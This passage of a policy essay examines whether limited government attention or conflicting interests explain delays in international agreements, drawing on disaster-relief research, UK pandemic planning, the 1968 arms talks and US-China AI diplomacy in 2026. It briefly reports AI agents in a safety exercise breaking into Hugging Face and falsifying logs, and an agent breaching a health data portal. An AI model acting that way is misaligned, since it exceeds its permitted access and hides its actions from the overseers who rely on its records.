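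Researchers could also compare the number of agreements reached before elections with the number reached at other times, using several countries with fixed election dates. This would show whether distraction reduces cooperation overall. They would need to sort the agreements by whether officials had the power to make the necessary concessions. If routine agreements continued at the usual rate while contested ones stalled and then revived after the vote, the evidence for an executive bottleneck would be much stronger. Payne's explanation could still account for that pattern, so the best tests would be interruptions that take a leader's time without changing the politics, such as a short illness.

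## Whether competing crises push new risks off the agenda

A war or recession takes up leaders' time, but it usually also changes their government's interests. If work on another risk stops at the same time, either could be the reason. The best evidence on the effect of distraction therefore comes from events unrelated to the decision, such as the Olympic Games, whose organisers set the dates years ahead.

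### Disasters that miss the news

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the killings at Columbine High School. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which entitled its victims to US relief.

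Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this happens regularly. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The American television networks covered about a tenth of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief to 19 per cent.

The worst disasters get both more news coverage and more relief, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would not show whether coverage itself increases relief. The researchers instead used two things that affect coverage but are unrelated to how badly people need help. One was the Olympics, and the other was "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gives to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the top three stories took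 up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

| | Chance of television coverage | Chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster happens during the Olympics | 5 points lower | 6 points lower |
| Top three stories run 2.4 minutes longer | 4 points lower | 3 points lower |

If other news affects relief only by displacing coverage of the disaster, dividing the second column by the first gives the effect of coverage on relief. For the longer top stories, 3 divided by 4 is 0.75, so losing news coverage lowers a disaster's chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The same calculation for the Olympics gives more than 100 points, which is impossible and shows how rough these estimates are. Using both measures together, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate an effect of 68 points, with a margin of error that extends from about 20 points to the maximum possible 100.

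This large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which networks cover only when there is little other news. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have received relief regardless of what else was in the news. Across all disasters, the average effect of coverage is probably no more than about 16 percentage points. Even so, a disaster during the Olympics must kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

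This is the best causal evidence that unrelated events can change what a government does, but it does not show that officials ran out of time. An ambassador can declare a disaster without consulting the president, and the Olympics take up little of an ambassador's time. Eisensee and Strömberg treat distracted officials as a rival explanation and try to rule it out. They removed the busiest third of each year's news, when a war or scandal might have occupied officials in Washington, and the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, although the smaller sample made it much less precise. They also removed the four most politically troubled Olympics and found the same fall in relief.

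Officials probably act less often on disasters that nobody has seen on television because they face less pressure to help and get less credit for it. If so, the ambassador might have done nothing in May 1999 even with an afternoon free. The study therefore shows one event crowding another out of the public's attention, and officials then responding to the public.

The same process puts slow dangers at a disadvantage. The networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. An estimated 38,920 people must die in a food shortage to attract as much coverage as one death in a volcanic disaster. A new global risk that has not yet killed anyone would presumably get even less coverage. Related events can help, though, as a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to be covered if the networks had reported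 one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

### Which subjects governments drop

Disaster relief is a small decision, and a government's main priorities may be harder to change. In *Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive*, Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011) examined the annual speeches in which governments set out their plans, such as the US State of the Union address. They sorted about 50,000 statements from Britain, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States into 19 subjects. For most of the countries, the data begin in the 1940s or 1950s.

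They measured how widely each speech spread its attention with a formula from information theory called entropy:

H = −Σ p ln(p)

Here p is the share of the speech that goes to one subject, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all subjects. A speech about one subject scores 0, and a speech divided equally among all 19 scores 2.94. Suppose a government's speech covers seven subjects, with 50 per cent on the economy, 25 per cent on defence and 5 per cent on each of the other five. It scores 1.44. If the economy then replaces the five small subjects and rises to 75 per cent, the score falls to 0.56.

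In the real speeches, the score fell when governments said more about foreign affairs, the economy, defence or the running of government. Foreign affairs had the largest effect. When its share rose by 20 percentage points, the score fell by about 0.21; the average score for American speeches was 2.12. Health, education, the environment and technology got more space when the speeches were broader. Jennings and colleagues conclude that governments must deal with a few core subjects and take up others when the core ones allow it. The score was almost the same whether the left or the right was in power.

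This result is partly arithmetic, because the score falls whenever a large subject grows at the expense of small ones, and the core subjects are large. Jennings and colleagues also say that core subjects do not crowd out one another, but their method could miss a straight swap between two of them, which would leave the score unchanged. The finding on defence disappeared when they left out the American speeches. A speech also records what a government wants people to think it is working on, which may differ from how its leaders spend their time.

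The distinction between core and optional subjects is still useful for AI. The study's coding system puts technology in the same category as space and communications, which governments mention when they have room. A government that thinks of frontier AI this way will tend to drop it during a war. If it treats AI as defence or foreign policy, AI may stay on the agenda, though the government will probably try to get ahead in AI rather than limit it.

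### Pandemic planning and a no-deal Brexit

A public inquiry can trace crowding out from one meeting to the next, in more detail than speeches and relief payments show. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes what happened when British officials had to prepare for a pandemic and for Brexit at the same time.

In October 2016 the UK government held Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of a flu pandemic, which produced 22 lessons. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was supposed to ensure that departments acted on them by 2018. But officials were also working on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. In November 2018 the board heard that this work had grown a great deal and would continue. The chair reminded everyone that prioritising one area should not mean deprioritising others.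 Two months later the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, paused all its work except Brexit and a few essential activities.

Reed reports in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* (BBC) that the board did not meet for a year up to November 2019. Almost 20 strands of pandemic work in the Department of Health slowed, paused or stopped, including plans to prepare care homes for severe flu. Scotland's equivalent board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Northern Ireland paused its revision of guidance on how hospitals and care services would cope with a surge of patients, and had not restarted it when COVID-19 appeared. In June 2020, the UK had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

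Brexit planning took people away from pandemic work, but the programme was already two years late, and Hallett concludes that it would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer. But without Yellowhammer, officials would have had all of 2019 to catch up before the virus reached the agenda in January 2020.

They might not have used it well. Exercises between 2003 and 2016, most of them before the Brexit referendum, had repeatedly exposed the same weaknesses in testing, tracing and hospital capacity. Hallett blames bureaucracy as well as a shortage of resources, because officials tended to write long plans rather than provide the laboratories and staff the plans called for. The Welsh board had apparently decided to wait for the UK government to update its 2011 flu strategy, but the update was never finished. In Northern Ireland, the civil contingencies branch had been short of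 money and staff for years, and the region had no devolved government between 2017 and 2020.

The Brexit planning also did some good. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that it had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, partly because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Michael Gove agreed, though both men had a reason to defend the planning because they had served in the government that did it. But the inquiry heard that officials had also learned more about supply chains, built closer relations with industry and increased stockpiles of critical medicines. Nobody has worked out whether these gains outweighed the lost work on care homes and hospitals.

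Yellowhammer strained staff capacity more than leaders' time, so a larger standing team would have helped. This kind of crowding out is common. Since 2009 at least 32 emergencies had forced the Cabinet Office to rearrange its priorities. Brexit also had a deadline, whereas a pandemic might not have come for decades.

### Al-Qaeda before September 2001

American leaders' handling of al-Qaeda in 2001 at first seems a purer case of scarce attention. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the official investigation of the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, on 25 January 2001. He asked for an urgent review of al-Qaeda by the "principals", the president's most senior foreign policy and security officials. They first met to discuss it on 4 September, a week before the attacks.

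No single crisis explains those seven months. The new administration had other priorities, including missile defence, and wanted deputies to review al-Qaeda policy together with policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan before the principals discussed it. The CIA and the Pentagon were also arguing about who would pay for an armed drone to hunt Osama bin Laden and who would be responsible for firing it. This dispute was friction between agencies, although a decision from above could have ended it sooner.

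The president was still being told about the subject. The commission counted more than 40 articles relating to bin Laden in his daily intelligence briefings between 20 January and 10 September, but this information was not leading to decisions. The commissioners thought the most important failure was one of imagination, because leaders did not grasp how serious the threat was. A long discussion among people with the power to act might have helped where more briefings of the same kind might not.

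Political will was missing too. Before the attacks, officials from both the Clinton and Bush administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable. The United States went to war there within a month of the attacks, as the crisis view would predict. Clarke told the commission that adopting all his January proposals immediately would not have prevented the attacks.

So the delay is well documented, but competition from other crises explains only part of it and may not have affected the outcome. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because commissions of inquiry examine the ignored warnings that preceded disasters, not the many that officials set aside without harm.

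### The arms talks of 1968

Of the three cases, only the American-Soviet arms talks concern an international agreement. On 1 July 1968 President Johnson announced that the two countries would soon begin discussing limits on nuclear missiles and on defences against them. By August they had agreed to hold a summit in the Soviet Union, and the White House planned to announce it on 21 August. On the evening of 20 August the Soviet ambassador told Johnson that Warsaw Pact troops were entering Czechoslovakia, and Johnson cancelled the announcement that night.

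The invasion did take up attention. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, its second day had the highest news pressure of any day in 1968. But Johnson still made time for arms control. He kept trying to arrange a summit through the autumn, though the president-elect, Richard Nixon, discouraged it. The obstacle was that Johnson could not go to the Soviet Union and meet its leaders while their tanks were in Prague. The invasion had made an agreement politically harder without making nuclear missiles any less dangerous, so the main change was in political will.

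An observer who had only the calendar would probably have called it crowding out, and only the record of Johnson's later efforts shows otherwise.

The postponement still had lasting effects. Nixon took office in January 1969, ordered a review and wanted Soviet help over Vietnam in return for progress on arms. The talks did not open until 17 November 1969, in Helsinki. The United States had first flight-tested missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target, on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion. By the time the talks opened, it had been developing them for more than another year, and the 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. An earlier start might not have produced a limit on warheads, since the Pentagon wanted missiles that carried several. It would at least have given the two sides more time to negotiate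 before either put such missiles into service.

### Public worry and government time

All this evidence assumes that when one problem gets more attention, others get less. Some psychologists have similarly claimed that ordinary people have a "finite pool of worry", so when one danger becomes more alarming, they worry less about others. Earlier research found signs of this after the 2008 recession, when doubts about climate change increased.

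COVID-19 provided a better test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*). Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", concern fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more likely to believe that climate change was real and caused by humans. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

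Public discussion did change. The researchers also collected about 124 million tweets sent from the UK, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) is an early account of a separate study that found a similar pattern. As COVID-19 spread, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not.

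The British survey has limitations. A third of the people in the first round did not answer the second, and school strikes and Extinction Rebellion protests between the two rounds may have raised concern while the pandemic was lowering it. Evensen and colleagues also suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people over the previous decade. Concern about a newer danger might fade more easily.

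The closest evidence on AI concerns two dangers from the same technology. Some critics fear that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms it already does, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Participants were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. However, they read the headlines only once, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of months of news coverage.

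These studies measure the public, and people can easily worry about two things at once. A cabinet's time is limited, so it behaves more like the tweets than the survey answers. Still, the findings suggest that public support for dealing with one risk can survive a crisis over another. A minister who drops work on an AI agreement for a year may find that voters still want one when she returns to it, unless the crisis has changed their view of the other country.

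### Whether the work starts again

The evidence of crowding out is strongest for staff, because governments keep records of who worked on what. The British records show officials leaving one emergency for another and boards failing to meet. The evidence is also good for small decisions that officials can drop without anyone noticing, such as relief for a borderline disaster. It is weaker for major decisions by leaders, because those tend to have several causes, as the delay over al-Qaeda did. None of these cases shows a crisis stopping an international agreement simply by using up leaders' time.

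A postponement may do little damage if the work resumes soon, which depends largely on whether anybody is required to resume it. A later response could not have helped the victims of the 1999 storm. Northern Ireland's officials could have restarted their pandemic work at any time in 2019, but no deadline required them to. The arms talks did restart, because both governments still wanted them and had teams of specialists ready, but by then the two sides faced a harder problem.

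To find out how often each of these things happens, researchers could list the risks that several governments were working on just before a major crisis and follow all of them for five years, including those that never led to a disaster. They would need to record whether each government moved its staff, cancelled its meetings or changed its aims. If work resumed with the same aims once the crisis passed, that would suggest that scarce attention caused the delay.

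## Whether more attention to AI has brought governments closer to an agreement

Governments paid increasing attention to AI between 2023 and late 2026, so the record on AI can show what happens when a risk moves up the agenda. If the attention view is right, agreements with real content should have followed. If the interests view is right, governments should have met and issued statements but accepted no limits. If the crisis view is right, little should have happened until something went wrong.

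### Measuring official attention

Researchers can't see most leaders' diaries, so they estimate attention to AI by counting how often it is mentioned. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) counts mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. These rose 21 per cent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, which was more than nine times the 2016 total. The figures depend heavily on method, since the previous year's edition counted 2,175 mentions for 2023.

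A legislator can mention AI in a few seconds, perhaps in a speech about subsidies for data centres. Segerie's narrower count for the US Congress excludes such speeches. He found 40 members by mid-2026, and the growth rate he reports implies about nine a year earlier. Forty is still a small minority of the 535 members.

Neither count covers the people who would have to approve an agreement between the main AI powers. What they discuss when they meet is a better sign of their attention. President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and American officials announced something about AI each time. This suggests that AI was regularly on both leaders' agendas by the end of the year, though they may have spent only a few minutes on it at each meeting.

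### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT made AI famous. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". No AI disaster had prompted this, so governments will evidently meet and express concern without one. But the declaration did not oblige them to take any specific action.

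In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that the United States and China would hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Later hosts changed the focus of the summits. The French government called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and the use of AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said there that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The Indian government called its February 2026 meeting in Delhi the AI Impact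 Summit and emphasised development and wider access to the technology.

Legislators were talking about AI more often while discussion at the summits focused less on its dangers. This is a problem for the simple view that more attention to AI brings an agreement closer. Only time spent on shared risks helps governments reach an agreement, and counting mentions of AI doesn't separate that time from time spent promoting the industry.

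In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly took a slower approach, creating a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and an annual dialogue for governments to discuss it. Both can continue while leaders are busy with a war. The panel may also help governments agree on the facts, which would remove one obstacle to an agreement. But it can't require a government to do anything, and better evidence about the risks won't settle which countries get to lead in AI.

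### The meeting that the Iran war delayed

Trump and Xi were due to meet in Beijing on 31 March 2026, but their governments postponed the meeting to 14–15 May because of the war with Iran. This is the clearest case so far of another crisis interrupting diplomacy on AI. It is also an example of the executive bottleneck, since nobody could take either president's place.

It is unclear how much the United States and China had planned to do about AI on the original date. In May they promised, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state groups from getting the most capable models. He added that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

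Officials then took about four months to begin talks, and held their first round around 19 September as part of the meetings just before the Washington summit. If the presidents had met on 31 March and officials had taken equally long afterwards, the talks would have started in early August. The war therefore probably delayed them by about six weeks. The delay would have done more harm if an opportunity had closed in the meantime, but there is no obvious sign that one did.

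The war also did not keep AI off the agenda once the leaders met. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists AI among the outcomes of the September summit, alongside tolls in the Strait of Hormuz, Iranian nuclear weapons, North Korea and Russia. Trump was also in the middle of a midterm election campaign, which his party went on to lose. The leaders were evidently still able to agree on AI despite these competing issues, at least when the agreement required little of either side.

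The wait for talks on AI was not unusually long, either. The May summit also led to a Board of Trade, through which the two countries are to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the board first met by video on 13 November, almost two months after the first talks on AI. This comparison is slightly too favorable to AI, because trade officials had been negotiating in other meetings all along.

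It is harder to explain why officials waited for a presidential summit before they started talking. Reagan's negotiators worked on the ozone treaty for half a year before he had to decide anything. If American and Chinese officials had been as free to discuss AI in March 2026, the war would have delayed the presidents' meeting but not the talks.

### The summer's incidents and the September agreement

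In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites both incidents as examples of what a warning system between Washington and Beijing might cover.

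Leaders of the AI companies also began asking for restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for placing outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. By the time the Chinese delegation arrived in the United States a few days later, AI's dangers were getting far more attention than they had in May.

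Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of AI talks. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day, but kept the term artificial intelligence. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical, though the Americans promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November".

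The summer's incidents cannot have caused the talks, since Bessent had promised them in May, but they may well have changed what the talks were about. In May he wanted to keep dangerous models away from outsiders. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by September he was concentrating on a way for the two governments to warn each other. The July break-in had shown why they might need one. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how one government would convince the other that it was not under attack if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

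The announcement did not define an incident or specify what each side must tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

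A shortage of time explains some of these gaps. A person on the Chinese negotiating side said that time had been very tight in September, so the two governments planned to deal with specific questions in November. The remark comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary lists three subjects for November: a common scale for classifying AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and ways to give more countries a voice. It adds that the policy window is open and both sides are willing.

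This is unusually direct evidence for the attention view, because someone close to the negotiations blames a lack of time. But it comes from one unnamed person, speaking through an outlet with a reason to present the talks as promising. The shortage also seems to have been of the negotiators' time, not the presidents'. In September, Bessent, He and their staff were responsible for AI along with tariffs, farm purchases and minerals. A separate team for AI would have eased that problem without taking any more of Trump's or Xi's time.

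### What Trump refused that week

Trump gave AI considerable attention in late September but did not want to slow it down. At the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the White House announced the dialogue, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

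On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. It is voluntary and does not involve any other country.

Trump refused stricter rules even though he was paying attention to AI, as the interests view predicts. By then he had heard the industry's warnings and had just discussed AI with the leader of the only country close to catching up. A government with little time might choose a voluntary accord, as he did, because it is quick, with no bill to pass and no foreign government to persuade. But Trump's stated reason was that stricter rules might make the United States lose its lead.

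At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. A longer briefing might have made him more worried, but not necessarily more willing to accept limits that also bind American companies.

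### From Washington to Shenzhen

The September agreement had no date for its next step. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). The foreign ministry may have had no role in a dialogue that belonged to the trade negotiators.

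On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release. This would require much less than the inspection agreement described at the beginning, because each government would explain how it tests models but would not let the other's inspectors test them. Bessent also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

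Six days later, the US Commerce Department announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. American rules already limited sales of these chips to China, and Beijing threatened countermeasures against the new restrictions. The restrictions matter a great deal to China. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that American chips will still provide about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, nearly half of it rented overseas. On these figures, rented chips will supply a little under a third of the total.

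The Treasury helped to draft these restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent was therefore running talks on shared risks while his department worked to hold back China's AI industry. He may see no contradiction, since he had said in May that the American lead made the talks possible, but Chinese officials have more reason to see one. If they expect the United States to use every available means to slow China down, they will be careful about describing China's accidents to American officials.

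Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be allowed to start major military actions by itself and that humans should always be involved. He called this important and said it had nothing to do with competition (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has answered that question or explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement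 covers more than the 2024 nuclear pledge but is much vaguer.

The incident channel had not advanced much either. The two governments said in September that they had agreed to establish one. By the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, and it remained unclear what the mechanism would cover or how it would work.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that the next round of talks was due on 27 November and that officials had prepared the agenda and participant list in person and online. The date was at the very end of the period the two sides had promised, after both presidents had left Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the round took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result.

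US and Chinese officials did meet that same week to discuss farm trade. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that a new working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss market access and agricultural regulations. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the following day, but it produced no specific commitments. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the two sides might want to begin with something easy. Officials seem to have had time for meetings that month, so the uncertainty over AI may be due more to the difficulty of the subject than to a crowded agenda.

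### How far each view explains the record

The agreements between the United States and China look similar despite the growth in attention.

| Date | What the two governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | To hold talks on AI, which took place in May 2024 | Whether the talks would continue |
| November 2024 | That humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
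| May 2026 | To start talks on best practices | When to meet and what to cover |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

None of these limits how capable an AI system either country may build or lets one country inspect the other's work. The incident channel is the most useful addition, if officials finish it. Attention led the two governments to resume talks after the first ones lapsed, but apart from the channel, they were in roughly the same position at the end of 2026 as two years earlier, with a dialogue and a statement about human control.

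Limited attention does explain part of the timing. The Iran war delayed the presidents' meeting, and negotiators apparently ran out of time in September. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that regular summits produce results once officials can settle most disputes without the presidents. The AI talks had not reached that point. They began only after a summit and still depended on when a few senior officials were available.

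But extra time does not easily explain the chip restrictions or Trump's refusal of guardrails, which both took deliberate effort. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He argues that any cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

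McGuire is probably right about limits on AI development, but he may be too pessimistic about the channel. Both governments would gain from avoiding a mistaken retaliation, and much of the remaining work is technical. Neither would have to give up its place in the AI race to agree on definitions, deadlines and contact points. If they still have none of these a year from now, a shortage of specialists or a fear of revealing secrets would be a more likely explanation than the race.

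The interests view also has a weakness: it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Bessent said the American lead made talks possible, while McGuire says they are difficult because China is close behind. If the talks had failed in May, someone could have blamed the same lead, since a country that is ahead has less reason to bargain. China may also value the talks for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing needs to preserve its relationship with Trump to stop further export controls. Offering to discuss AI helps with that and requires little of Beijing. The view does imply one firm prediction, that rivals will not accept limits that hurt their interests, however closely they study the danger. Nothing has contradicted that prediction so far.

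The events of 2026 are a fair test of the crisis view only for small crises. The agents' break-ins frightened people in the industry but did little lasting harm, and the remedy that followed was an easy one, of the same sort that the superpowers adopted after the Cuban missile crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects the harsher version of the crisis view to hold for military AI. He told VOA that fatal mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and urged governments to study the likely errors before they happen.

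Alarm about AI has also encouraged measures against China. According to HK01, Amodei urged Congress in late November to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, citing safety and the need to control the pace of development. Two months earlier, he had called for global cooperation. The two positions are compatible, since someone might want to slow a rival first and negotiate later. His company would also benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Still, the example shows that a policymaker who takes the danger seriously may choose rivalry over a treaty.

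### Too short a record

Three years is not long enough to separate the causes, because AI systems became more capable, their failures became more visible and governments paid more attention at the same time. Nobody can say how the United States and China would have behaved if attention had grown without the incidents, or if the incidents had happened while leaders were focused on something else.

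Almost all the recent evidence also comes from one pair of leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge. If he is right, the talks may owe more to a personal relationship than to AI, and they may not outlast it. In the United States, the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. At least one Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though her party may not agree with her.

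The public record doesn't cover what the two sides said in private. Diplomats may have exchanged more about the July break-in than either government has admitted, or the channel may formally exist but go unused. The result of the November round would help show which is true, as would any progress when Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Even from a complete record of these three years, people could draw the wrong conclusion about the chances of an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear test ban in 1963, although less than two years earlier, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, an observer would have had good reason to conclude that the two countries' interests ruled one out.

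## How scarce attention affects the odds, timing and design of an AI agreement

The record since 2023 is too short for estimating the odds of an AI agreement. An example with invented numbers can still show how attention and interests combine, and why it matters how many governments must agree and how often their leaders must take part.

### An invented example

Suppose two governments each have AI on the leader's agenda in 30 per cent of quarters, and neither's timing affects the other's. Their attention then overlaps in 9 per cent of quarters (0.3 × 0.3), and the chance of at least one overlap in two years, or eight quarters, is 53 per cent (1 − 0.91⁸). If five governments have to agree, all five attend to AI in only 0.24 per cent of quarters (0.3⁵), and the chance of an overlap within two years is about 2 per cent.

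Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the governments' interests permit a deal, and that they always reach one if their interests permit it and their attention overlaps. Two governments then have an 11 per cent chance of a deal within two years (0.2 × 0.53). The table shows how this chance changes if each leader attends to AI twice as often, or if interests are twice as likely to permit a deal. The last column is for an agreement that needs both leaders' attention in two separate quarters, perhaps once to give negotiators a mandate and once to approve concessions.

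| | Chance of a deal if one overlap is enough | Chance of a deal if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11% | 3% |
| Each leader attends to AI in 60% of quarters | 19% | 17% |
| Interests permit a deal with probability 40% | 21% | 6% |

If a deal needs only one overlap, doubling attention helps slightly less than doubling the chance that interests permit a deal, but if it needs two, doubling attention helps far more. In either case, extra attention cannot raise the chance of a deal above 20 per cent, because in the other 80 per cent of cases the leaders would study the deal and refuse it.

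The calculation so far assumes that the two leaders turn to AI at unrelated times. A shared shock, such as an AI accident that alarms every government, would make their attention coincide. Suppose that such a shock puts AI on every leader's agenda in 5 per cent of quarters, and that leaders turn to it separately in other quarters, just often enough for each to focus on AI in 30 per cent of quarters overall. Although no leader spends more time on AI than before, the chance of an overlap within two years rises from 53 to 63 per cent for two governments, and from about 2 to 34 per cent for five. The chance of a deal among the five rises from 0.4 to 7 per cent.

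A shock therefore helps most when an agreement needs many governments, provided it doesn't set them against each other. If it leads two rivals to trade accusations, and the chance that their interests permit a deal falls to 10 per cent, their chance of a deal is only 6 per cent, compared with 11 per cent without any shocks. Regular summits also bring leaders' attention together, without requiring a disaster.

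The 30 and 20 per cent are guesses, and real leaders do not turn their attention to AI independently. A president who becomes worried about AI can telephone her counterpart, which makes overlaps more likely than in the example. Close study may also make a government more or less willing to agree. But the example suggests that an agreement is easier to reach if few governments have to approve it at the start and their leaders have to act only once or twice.

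### How long negotiations take

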